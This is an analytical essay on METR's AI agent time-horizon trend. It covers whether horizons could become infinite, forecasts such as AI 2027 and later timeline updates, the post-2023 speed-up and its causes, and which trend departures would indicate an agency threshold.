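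Error repair is one skill that could produce the bend, because the horizon is proportional to 1/(1 − r), where r is the share of serious mistakes that an agent repairs. If r starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point a month, the horizon doubles in five months, reaches ten times its starting value after nine, and is infinite after ten. If the unrepaired share instead halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months forever. Error repair can therefore produce either curve, depending on whether agents learn to repair the last few kinds of mistake as easily as the earlier ones.

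Agents have become better at recovering from their own errors. Kwa and colleagues found that an early GPT-4 model got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of the 31 failed runs they read, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later o1. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents recover without outside help, Claude Sonnet 4.5's error recovery rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than Claude 3.7's on the same tasks.

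But longer work seems to make repair harder. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested five models on workloads of increasing size. As the workload grew about sixteenfold, the share of failures that agents repaired within seven further checks fell from 87.9% to 73.0%, so the unrepaired share more than doubled. Every model got worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when an agent departs from the expected sequence of actions, the chance that its next action also departs from it is 22.7 percentage points higher. An agent whose r falls as a task goes on can keep improving at every length without approaching an infinite horizon.

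### Infinitely many doublings in seventy months

In his first comment on METR's trend, Kokotajlo suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last. If the first takes seven months, the next three take 6.3, 5.7 and 5.1, and the total for infinitely many is

7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

The first four doublings take 24 months instead of 28. The table follows both curves from a horizon of one hour.

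| Months elapsed | Steady seven-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 24 | 11 hours | 16 hours |
| 36 | 35 hours | 116 hours |
| 48 | 116 hours | 2,000 hours (one working year) |
| 60 | 380 hours | 363,000 hours (about 180 working years) |
| 70 | 1,024 hours | infinite |

After two years the curves differ by a factor of about 1.5, too small to detect given METR's margins of error for its strongest agents. After four years they differ by a factor of about 17. Most of the evidence that could distinguish them arrives in the second half of the period, when little time is left to act on it.

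The date when the horizon becomes infinite is very sensitive to how quickly the doubling times shrink. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, the recent pace, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in three years. With a 5% reduction it takes six years, and with a 1% reduction it takes thirty.

We can roughly test the same rule by running it backwards. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and every doubling has been 10% shorter than the one before, the 16 doublings since GPT-2 should have taken about 13 years. They took less than eight. If each doubling was instead 5% shorter, they should have taken about seven and a half years, which is close to what happened, and the horizon would become infinite in late 2032. But the data fit about as well with two steady rates, in which the horizon doubled every 6.7 months or so from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7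 Sonnet and about every 3.9 months from then until November 2026. Steady doubling never makes the horizon infinite, and a single change of training method could explain the change in rate.

Data from other fields do not settle the question either. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons in fields including competition mathematics, where they doubled about every three months, and Tesla's self-driving software, where they doubled about every twenty months. Growth in every field was consistent with an exponential or slightly faster trend, and none showed a slowdown.

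### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Skeptics object that the argument assumes a system that matches experts on tasks of every length will be built. If steady doubling cannot produce such a system, then either growth will speed up or the current path does not lead there. The definition of an infinite horizon gives no reason to expect faster growth rather than a path that falls short.

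The argument that horizons must become infinite can even support a later forecast. Suppose somebody believed that AI would match human experts once its horizon reached a month, and forecast a date by extending METR's line. Learning that a true match requires an infinite horizon should make that person expect it later. Only a cause of acceleration, such as a falling number of new skills per doubling, would justify an earlier date. After a long exchange on this point, one participant in the discussion of METR's paper was less convinced by the definition and more interested in whether going from one hour to ten hours is harder than going from one year to ten years.

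The argument also doesn't establish when growth must speed up. Horizons could grow exponentially until the last few doublings and then rise much more steeply. Lifland and Kokotajlo think this is possible but unlikely. They expect growth to speed up visibly well before the end, because the cause they propose should already act at shorter task lengths. Their case therefore depends on how skills are spread across task lengths, which nobody has measured for tasks of months or years.

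### How to count human failure

People also fail at long tasks, but METR ignores their failures when it estimates how long a task takes, while it counts an agent's failures against its horizon. On METR's first suite, the people it timed had a 50% chance of success on tasks of about 98 minutes. The curve fitted to their results gives a success rate of about 22% at sixteen hours and less than 10% at a working month. An AI system exactly as reliable as those people at every task length would therefore have a 50% horizon of about 98 minutes, which is shorter than GPT-5's, and not an infinite one.

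The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, so METR's method would count it as a seven-year task. Many excellent mathematicians had tried and failed before him, so an AI system that failed at an equally hard problem would not be doing worse than people usually do in seven years. Similarly, a system that succeeded on half of all ten-year tasks might already be more capable than any person.

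A related objection is that no complex system is perfectly reliable. Even a tiny yearly chance of an irreversible mistake adds up, so the success rate must eventually fall below 50%, which makes the horizon finite.

Lifland's reply uses speed. Suppose an AI system is no better than a human coder but works a hundred times faster, and gets as much time as the person had. It can make a hundred attempts. If a person succeeds on 2% of tasks of some length, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is

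1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

So the system would have an infinite 80% horizon if human success never fell below about 1.6% at any task length. The reply works only if the system can recognize which attempt succeeded. A program can often check this for software, but judgment tasks have no such check.

Another way out is to compare agents with people directly, as the LessWrong analysis that found a doubling time of 1.9 months did. Its horizon ends where an AI model stops being more reliable than METR's participants. The analysis writes METR's success curve for a task of d minutes as

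p = σ(α + β log₂ d)

where α sets the starting level and β, a negative number, sets how quickly success falls with length. With α_h and β_h for people, the two curves cross at

H = 2^((α_h − α)/(β − β_h))

GPT-5's success rate started well above the human rate but fell faster as tasks got longer, so the curves crossed at 269 minutes. For a 50% horizon to become infinite, β would have to reach zero, meaning that task length no longer affected success. The human-relative horizon becomes infinite as soon as β equals the human slope, provided the model still starts higher. This condition is much easier to meet because human success also falls as tasks get longer.

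The analysis then fitted two curves to the human-relative horizons, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. With a penalty for the hyperbola's extra parameter, the hyperbola fit the human-relative horizons better, while the exponential fit METR's 50% horizons better. The fit left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their data were poor, and its result depended heavily on which models were included. The hyperbola reached infinity in 2026, or in 2027 if the models were compared with better people than those METR timed.

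Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 444 billion minutes, against 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because its slope had almost reached the human one. The exponent is divided by the difference between the slopes, so doubling that small difference would reduce the horizon to its square root, from 444 billion minutes to about 670,000, or five and a half working years. The human baseline matters as much. METR regards its participants as weakly motivated, and if skilled people could do half of the sixteen-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes. The post's author warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally. The safest interpretation is that Opus 4.5 was at least as reliable as METR's participants on tasks of the lengths METR had tested.

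### AI 2027 and the models that followed

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The forecast behind it put 45% weight on faster-than-exponential growth in task horizons, with each doubling 10% easier than the last.

A critic who writes as titotal pointed out that under this rule the date of the infinite horizon does not depend on the present horizon. The doubling times add up to the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each one shrinks, so a model that starts at 15 nanoseconds reaches an infinite horizon on the same day as one that starts at 15 minutes. The forecasters replied that someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because shorter tasks lie earlier on the curve. In the worked example, starting ten doublings lower means a first doubling of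 about 20 months and an infinite horizon after about 200 months instead of 70.

Titotal also ran the forecast backwards and found that its faster-than-exponential version fitted past horizons badly. The forecasters attributed much of the poor fit to an error in their code and admitted they had not run this test before publishing. After they corrected the code error and other faults, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

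By December 2025, 80% horizons had also grown more slowly than the *AI 2027* parameters predicted, while METR's plain exponential had held up for most of a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the old forecast with one that tracks computing, research labor and automation in more detail. The new model still allows for shrinking doublings, through a parameter d. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as much progress as the one before. Progress is measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Doublings get easier if d is below 1, stay equally hard if d is 1, and get harder if d is above 1.

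Changing that one setting can move the results by years. The table gives the model's dates for an Automated Coder and for superintelligence. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work.

| Milestone and settings | Doublings get easier | Doublings equally hard (d = 1) |
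|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's settings | 2029 | 2034 |
| Superintelligence, default settings | July 2034 (d = 0.92) | after 2045 |
| Superintelligence, settings chosen to resemble *AI 2027* | December 2027 (d = 0.85) | November 2034 |

With the default settings and d at 0.99, the Automated Coder arrives in January 2040. The date also depends on the present growth rate. When Kokotajlo kept d at 1 but used a doubling time of about four months, his date moved from 2034 to 2030.

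Part of the sensitivity comes from the model's distant end point. Lifland estimates that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of about 130 years, which a critic called complete overkill for automating enough coding to change how research works. Going from a working week to 130 working years takes 12.7 doublings. If the first doubling takes seven months, all of them take 89 months at a steady pace, or 52 if each is 10% shorter than the last. If the first takes 3.6 months, the totals are 46 and 27 months. Faster growth has therefore halved the effect of the disputed setting, from about three years to about a year and a half.

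The forecasters moved their dates earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to four. By August the AI Futures Project judged that AI was advancing at about 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That forecast has held up better than the 2025 data suggested, but this is weak support for the infinite-horizon argument. In December 2025 Kokotajlo had leaned against reading the speed-up as the start of the bend, because benchmarks that should not bend had sped up too and companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning at a pace he did not think could last. Growth has not slowed since, but the increasing use of AI in research could explain that without infinite horizons.

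In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead shifted most of their weight from horizons to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They wrote that the horizon method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one is enough, and because people disagree so strongly about the bend. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. This calculation assumes steady growth and a finite target, yet gives almost the same date as his horizon-based forecast, so the early date does not depend on horizons becoming infinite.

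### Whether a bend would be a threshold

The kind of bend Kokotajlo and Lifland describe is not in itself an agency threshold. In their account, agents gradually get better at planning and repair, and each improvement helps more on long tasks than on short ones. This does not require a new ability or a change in kind in how an agent pursues its goals.

The horizon may also become infinite because it is measured in human time. Suppose chess players had measured the best program by how long a grandmaster needed to think per move to beat it. The figure would have risen for decades, then shot up to infinity around the time of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. A direct measure of the quality of play would show nothing special then. Human time works as a scale for AI only while people can still do the tasks more reliably than the machine. Consistent with this, Opus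 4.5's horizon was already close to infinite in late 2025 on one way of counting, but agents did not suddenly become able to manage projects of any length.

Smooth growth that speeds up could still have the consequences people fear from a threshold, because each new model would improve on the last by more. Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes 3.6 months, each later doubling takes 10% less time, and a leading company releases a model every two and a half months. The next release would multiply the horizon by about 1.6. Once agents could do a year's work, a release would multiply it by 2.4, and once they could do a forty-year career's work, by about five. A safety team would still have two and a half months to test each model, though later releases would add much more to the work a model could do on its own.

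Horizons could also become infinite because of a real threshold. Kokotajlo notes that forecasters could model the move to infinity either as a smooth acceleration or as a "discontinuous phase shift", a sudden break at some unknown date. If someone expects a break but doesn't know when, their probability that it has happened should rise fairly smoothly over time. Their average forecast would then curve upwards gradually even though they expect the actual horizon to jump. The smooth curve would reflect their uncertainty about the date and wouldn't imply that agency will arrive gradually.

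## Which departures from the trend would point to a threshold

A bend or jump in the horizon curve would not by itself show that agents had crossed an agency threshold, because it could also come from a new training method, a change in METR's tasks, or AI systems speeding up the research that improves them. A departure from the trend is evidence of a threshold only if it would be more likely with a threshold than without one.

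The signals below concern thresholds that change what an agent can do, such as an integration jump. A change only in an agent's goals might not affect any of them.

### A jump that later models keep

An integration jump should produce a model well above the trend line, followed by models that stay above it. For the strongest agents on METR's second suite, "well above" means more than about 2.3 times the trend value. The later models matter because luck is less likely to make several estimates in a row too high than just one.

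The table shows three histories that start from a trend in which the horizon doubles every seven months. Each number is the best agent's horizon divided by the horizon the old trend predicts for that date.

| Months since the change | Fourfold jump, then the old pace | Fourfold jump, then no growth | No jump, but doublings every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
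| 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.1 |

Someone who expects an agency threshold should look for a jump that leaves task horizons above the old trend. A jump followed by a stall looks more like a gain that came early, as when o1-preview jumped ahead on the WeirdML benchmark and the models after it barely improved for months. In the histories compared here, a lasting jump and a faster pace of growth reach the same point after fifteen months, so you can't tell from a large gap above the old trend which of the two caused it.

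Even a lasting jump can have a cause other than a threshold. A company may train a much larger model than its earlier ones. Leaked information suggested that Claude Mythos, for example, belonged to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. If spending later returns to its usual path, later models should drift back towards the old trend. METR may also have changed its tasks, and it can check whether that caused the jump by running older models on the new ones. Or the jump may fall in a range of task lengths where longer tasks are hardly harder for AI, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between two and thirty minutes.

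The best recent candidate for such a departure is Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was about half a doubling above even the faster trend in February 2026. Later models kept that gain without adding another jump. Time horizons grew from twelve hours for Opus 4.6 to a working week for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. That is about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. This is only a rough check, because METR measured the two models on different task suites.

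### How long a change of slope takes to notice

A change in the doubling time is harder to see than a jump, because the old and new curves start from the same point. If the doubling time falls from d₁ to d₂ months, the new curve is k doublings above the old one after

t = k / (1/d₂ − 1/d₁)

months. For a fall from 7 to 3.6 months, the curves separate by 0.135 doublings a month. The new curve is twice the old one after about 7 months and four times the old one after about 15. A single model at the top of METR's second suite would have cleared the 2.3-fold margin after about nine.

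Agents would keep improving while the new curve diverged from the old one. If the change happened when the best agent's horizon was 40 hours, then by the time the new curve was twice as high as the old one, agents would be completing tasks of about 167 hours, or a month of work. By the time it was four times as high, they would be completing tasks of almost 700 hours, or about four months of work.

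The wait would not be much shorter if growth sped up again from here. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 2.5, the new curve would take about eight months to reach twice the old one. By then the horizon would have grown from one working week to almost ten.

Averaging results from several companies' models shortens the delay in detecting a departure from the trend by reducing errors that the models do not share. The delay grows when a company uses a model internally for months before outsiders test it. It also grew for half of 2026, when METR had no test suite that could reliably measure the best agents.

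### The speed-up after 2023

The growth of horizons has already changed pace once, so both the arithmetic and the explanations can be tested. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, sped up by 90% in April 2024. It dated a 40% speed-up in METR's horizons to October 2024. A 40% speed-up shortens a seven-month doubling time to five months. By the formula, the new curve would then take seventeen and a half months to reach twice the old one, which would have been in spring 2026. METR suspected a change earlier, in March 2025, and its January 2026 measurements, fifteen months after Epoch's date, made the case much stronger.

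Cotra's January 2026 median forecast was a task horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half that median within weeks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

In March, Cotra raised her forecast for the end of the year by two doublings, to above 100 hours, because of one striking result with a wide margin of error. By November the best agents were at about a working week, the 80th percentile of her January forecast. So far, her January median looks too low by about 0.7 doublings and her March guess too high by about 1.3.

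Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran a cleaner test in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will build their own software with AI agents. They fitted a trend to the leading models released before February 2025, when the first coding agents arrived, and compared it with the models that followed. All eight later models had longer horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. That is 1.85 doublings, or about thirteen months of progress at the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months.

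If each model had an even chance of falling on either side of the line, all eight would land above it by luck less than once in 250 times. But the eight results are not independent, because a line fitted slightly too low puts every later model above it. Malo and colleagues also warn that their choice of models and changes in the tasks may have affected the result. The gap could also come from either a jump or a faster pace of growth.

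Task horizons for models since 2023 were estimated to double every 129 days, with a 95% interval from 102 to 154 days. Extending that trend predicted a horizon of one working week around December 2026, while the slower trend from 2019 predicted it in November 2027. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, already had a horizon of about that length, so even the faster trend's prediction was a few months late.

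### What caused the speed-up

Reinforcement learning best explains when the speed-up happened and which measures showed it. For three of its four measures, Epoch AI fitted one line to reasoning models and another to the rest, and this pair of lines predicted the following six months better than seven other curves did. The fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for these restrictions. Epoch also cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

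This pattern suggests that models improved most on the kinds of task they were trained on. It is weaker evidence about agency, because five attempts without tools leave little room for long-range planning. A model could have become a much better planner and still gained little on WeirdML.

Spending on training doesn't explain the change by itself. According to *METR Time Horizons*, computing used in training had grown three- to fourfold a year, and horizons had grown about as fast. Horizons then began growing about tenfold a year, but the growth of computing didn't speed up to match. After two years at the new pace, horizons would be about ten times longer than at the old one.

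How developers divided the training budget did change, however. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a fixed budget and a developer increases that share tenfold every year, it would use the whole budget after two years and could then grow only as fast as the budget. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, raises the possibility that laboratories were scaling up expensive methods from a very low base. The resulting speed-up would be real but temporary.

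At about the same time, developers began letting models use much more computation to answer each question. METR did not replace its task suite until January 2026. The new suite shortened the measured doubling time by more than a month, but growth in Epoch's index, which does not depend on METR's suite, also sped up.

An agency threshold could also have caused the change, but it would not explain why the gains cluster in programming and mathematics, or why the speed-up arrived with a training method that developers chose because it improves such work. Reinforcement learning might itself have pushed agents over a threshold, but then gains should have appeared on work that the training did not cover, and there is little evidence that they did.

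This explanation predicts a slowdown, which has not happened so far. Something else may have started driving growth as the easy gains from reinforcement learning ran out, and the leading candidate is AI's own contribution to research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for that contribution inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR's estimated twofold speed-up applies to well-specified tasks.

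The public evidence rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests this ratio may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

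METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing is not the cause of the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

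The computing that researchers use for experiments is separate from the computing that trains the final model, and it may have contributed more than METR's 80% suggests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing, since ideas are worth little until somebody tests them. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which

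software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labor and the company doubles its research computing to match, software progress doubles, and labor accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that split to METR's 80% would put AI's share at about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

Epoch AI's index, which is produced outside Anthropic, is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score in November 2025 was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026. That gain of 20 points in a year is 1.4 times the average since September 2024, which is about 14 points a year. The ratio matches METR's figure for all developers and is clearly lower than the figure for Anthropic alone.

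The index is only partly independent of METR's horizons. Developers train models on the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain, so the same training could raise both measures without an equal gain on other work. The agreement between the two makes it unlikely that a flaw in METR's task suite caused the acceleration, but it does not show that the acceleration extends to work no benchmark covers.

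### How feedback bends the curve without new agency

AI can speed up research without pursuing any long-range goal. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a script that tests an idea, and the agent writes in ten minutes what would have taken her two hours. She picks the idea, reads the result and decides what to try next. The agent's job ends when the script runs, but her company can now test more ideas per week, so the next model, which writes better scripts, arrives sooner.

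Greenblatt's formula gives a sense of the effect. If AI multiplies research labor by 3.5 while research computing keeps to its earlier path, software progress goes twice as fast. Now suppose that each doubling of the task horizon makes research labor 20% more productive. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of

1.2^0.55 ≈ 1.11

with each doubling. If horizons grew in step with software progress, each doubling would take about 10% less time than the one before, and growth would be twice as fast after seven doublings. This is the same bend that some forecasters derive from infinite horizons, but here it comes entirely from faster research. The real bend would probably be gentler, because horizons also depend on training computing, which AI help does not directly increase.

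Feedback of this kind cannot explain the 2024 speed-up. Popst points out that Epoch's index accelerated at least eighteen months before AI coding tools began to help researchers. He dates that help to models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the autumn of 2025. So there were probably two accelerations, the first caused by reinforcement learning and the second largely by AI's help with research and the computing that went with it.

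The second acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated its acceleration at about 1.7, and that METR arrived at 1.9 after adding more unreleased models. He says Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Feedback from AI-assisted research and an agency threshold should affect the trend differently. Faster research affects the horizon through the next model, so it changes the slope, and the change should appear first at companies that use AI most heavily in research. A threshold inside a model would change what that model can do, and an outside tester would find the difference on the day of its release. A slope change is therefore weak evidence for a threshold, especially now that feedback is a known cause that could make the slope steeper again.

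### Success that no longer falls with length

An agent that could keep to a goal indefinitely should do about as well on a forty-hour task as on an eight-hour one, if the steps were equally hard. At present, the best agents reach 50% success at a given task length well before they reach 80%. If the 50% horizon is 5.5 times the 80% horizon, the delay is about two and a half doublings, or nearly nine months at the recent pace. If success levelled off at 90% for all long tasks, both horizons would exceed the longest tasks in the suite at the same time, and the delay would disappear.

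METR's formula could hide such a change. It assumes that success keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer, so it cannot represent a plateau. Fitted to an agent whose success rate levelled off at 90%, it would produce a very flat curve, with an extremely long 50% horizon and a much shorter 80% horizon. The gap between the two horizons would appear to widen when it should close. The raw success rates on tasks of eight, sixteen and forty hours would be a safer guide.

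The published figures show no lasting convergence.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| Best model in Malo and colleagues | April 2026 | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 5.6 |

GPT-5's figures come from METR's first suite and the others from its second. In early 2026, readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two horizons, which had moved together for years, were diverging. One suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates, and another reported that some METR staff thought so too. The April model's ratio was back at GPT-5's level, which supports that suspicion, although its 50% horizon was above the range METR considers reliable.

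Nguyen and Fithian give another reason to distrust small changes in the ratio. On eleven of twelve measures, a version of METR's formula that gives every model the same slope predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version with separate slopes. The same-slope version, the best simple method for estimating a horizon, also fixes the ratio between the two horizons, so it could never show them converging.

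Success could also level off because long projects break into short ones. Cotra compares a typical months-long software project to a school test with 100 questions that take 30 seconds each. If all long work were like that, agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and keeping records while others carried out the pieces. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

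A team of models like that might pursue a distant goal even if no single model in it had changed in kind. Distinguishing this from a change in a single model would require long tasks that are hard to divide. Cotra's example is a mathematician who works on one hard conjecture for a year. A colleague of hers suggests measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team of people would need, so that work many people could share would add little to a task's length. If success levelled off on that scale too, easy division would no longer explain it.

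### Distant fields and judgment tasks

A general gain in planning should help in fields that have little else in common. If a new model stopped making the planning errors behind 80% of its failures in both software and operating a computer by sight, its horizon would grow fivefold in each, perhaps from 40 hours to 200 in software and from half an hour to two and a half hours in computer use. Better vision would lengthen only the computer-use horizon, and more coding practice would mainly lengthen the software one. The sign to look for is growth by the same factor in both fields, since their horizons would still be very different.

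Improvement in many fields at once could come from making a model larger or from training it on all of those fields, so the test works best in fields that no developer has targeted. Epoch found an acceleration on three measures, but they are too similar to count because they depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Growth on the less familiar WeirdML index had not sped up by April 2026.

Judgment tasks are even further from what developers train on. If the same release brought a jump on software tasks and closed the gap with people on judgment tasks, a narrow improvement in coding would be a poor explanation. Models still fell short of people in METR's November tests of evaluation design and philosophical argument. According to Newsroom America, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

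Better scores on judgment tasks could have other causes besides better judgment. A developer could train a model on experts' ratings until it had learned their preferences, or the model might write more persuasively without judging any better. METR would need new raters and new questions to rule these out, and it would also need to measure more often than once a year. Since agency and judgment are different abilities, an agent could become far more persistent without narrowing the gap.

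### Gains without extra cost

If an agent's existing skills began to work together, its task horizon could jump without more training or more computing per task. A model of ordinary size and cost would then complete far longer tasks than its predecessor.

This signal is weak by itself because costs fall quickly anyway. Malo and colleagues cite the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the Aider coding benchmark. Its price fell about 39-fold between December 2024 and August 2025, from $186.50 to $4.80, with no sign of a threshold. *METR Time Horizons* already describes the gains of 2024 and 2025 as nearly free, because computing had not grown faster than before. Similarly, METR found that training computing does not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

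A fair comparison between models has to count every kind of computing. A model that took little computing to train can still use a hundred times more than an older one on each task, and a company can use a lot of computing on experiments that aren't counted in the final training run. Toby Ord has argued that using more computing to produce longer answers drove much of the recent growth in capabilities. A gain that persisted when testers gave the old and new models the same amount of computing per task would be stronger evidence of a threshold, though a better algorithm could still explain it.

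### Which signals would be hard to explain together

Each ordinary explanation predicts some of these signals and not others.

| Signal | Training on verifiable tasks | More computing | AI help with research | Integration jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting level jump | possible | if one model is much larger | unlikely in one release | expected |
| Steeper slope | expected | expected | expected | possible |
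| Success level on tasks that resist division | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely | expected |
| Untargeted fields rise together | unlikely | possible | gradually | expected |
| Judgment gap closes in the same release | unlikely | possible | gradually | possible |
| Same cost per task and in training | possible | ruled out | possible | possible |

The strongest evidence for a threshold would be a lasting jump in task horizon from a single release, with gains even in fields its developers had not targeted, a level success rate on long tasks that can't be split into shorter ones, and no rise in cost. More computing power could explain the jump and its breadth but not the unchanged cost. Training on verifiable tasks could explain the jump and the cost but not the gains in untargeted fields. A new task suite could not explain the jump if METR had run the previous model on the same tasks. Improvement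 on tasks that require judgment would strengthen the case, but a lack of improvement would weaken it only slightly.

The initial probability of a threshold is low, so even this combination might not make one likely. Under the earlier assumptions, someone who began at 50% would put the chance that the next doubling contains a threshold at about 2.6%. If a crossing would produce the whole pattern 40% of the time and ordinary causes would produce it 2% of the time, seeing the pattern would multiply the odds by 20 and raise the probability from 2.6% to about 35%. A steeper slope that was equally likely with or without a crossing would leave the probability at 2.6%.

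The 2% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If ordinary causes produced the pattern in only 0.2% of releases, the same calculation would give 84%. Nobody can yet estimate that rate from data, because there is no record of past releases scored on all of these signals.
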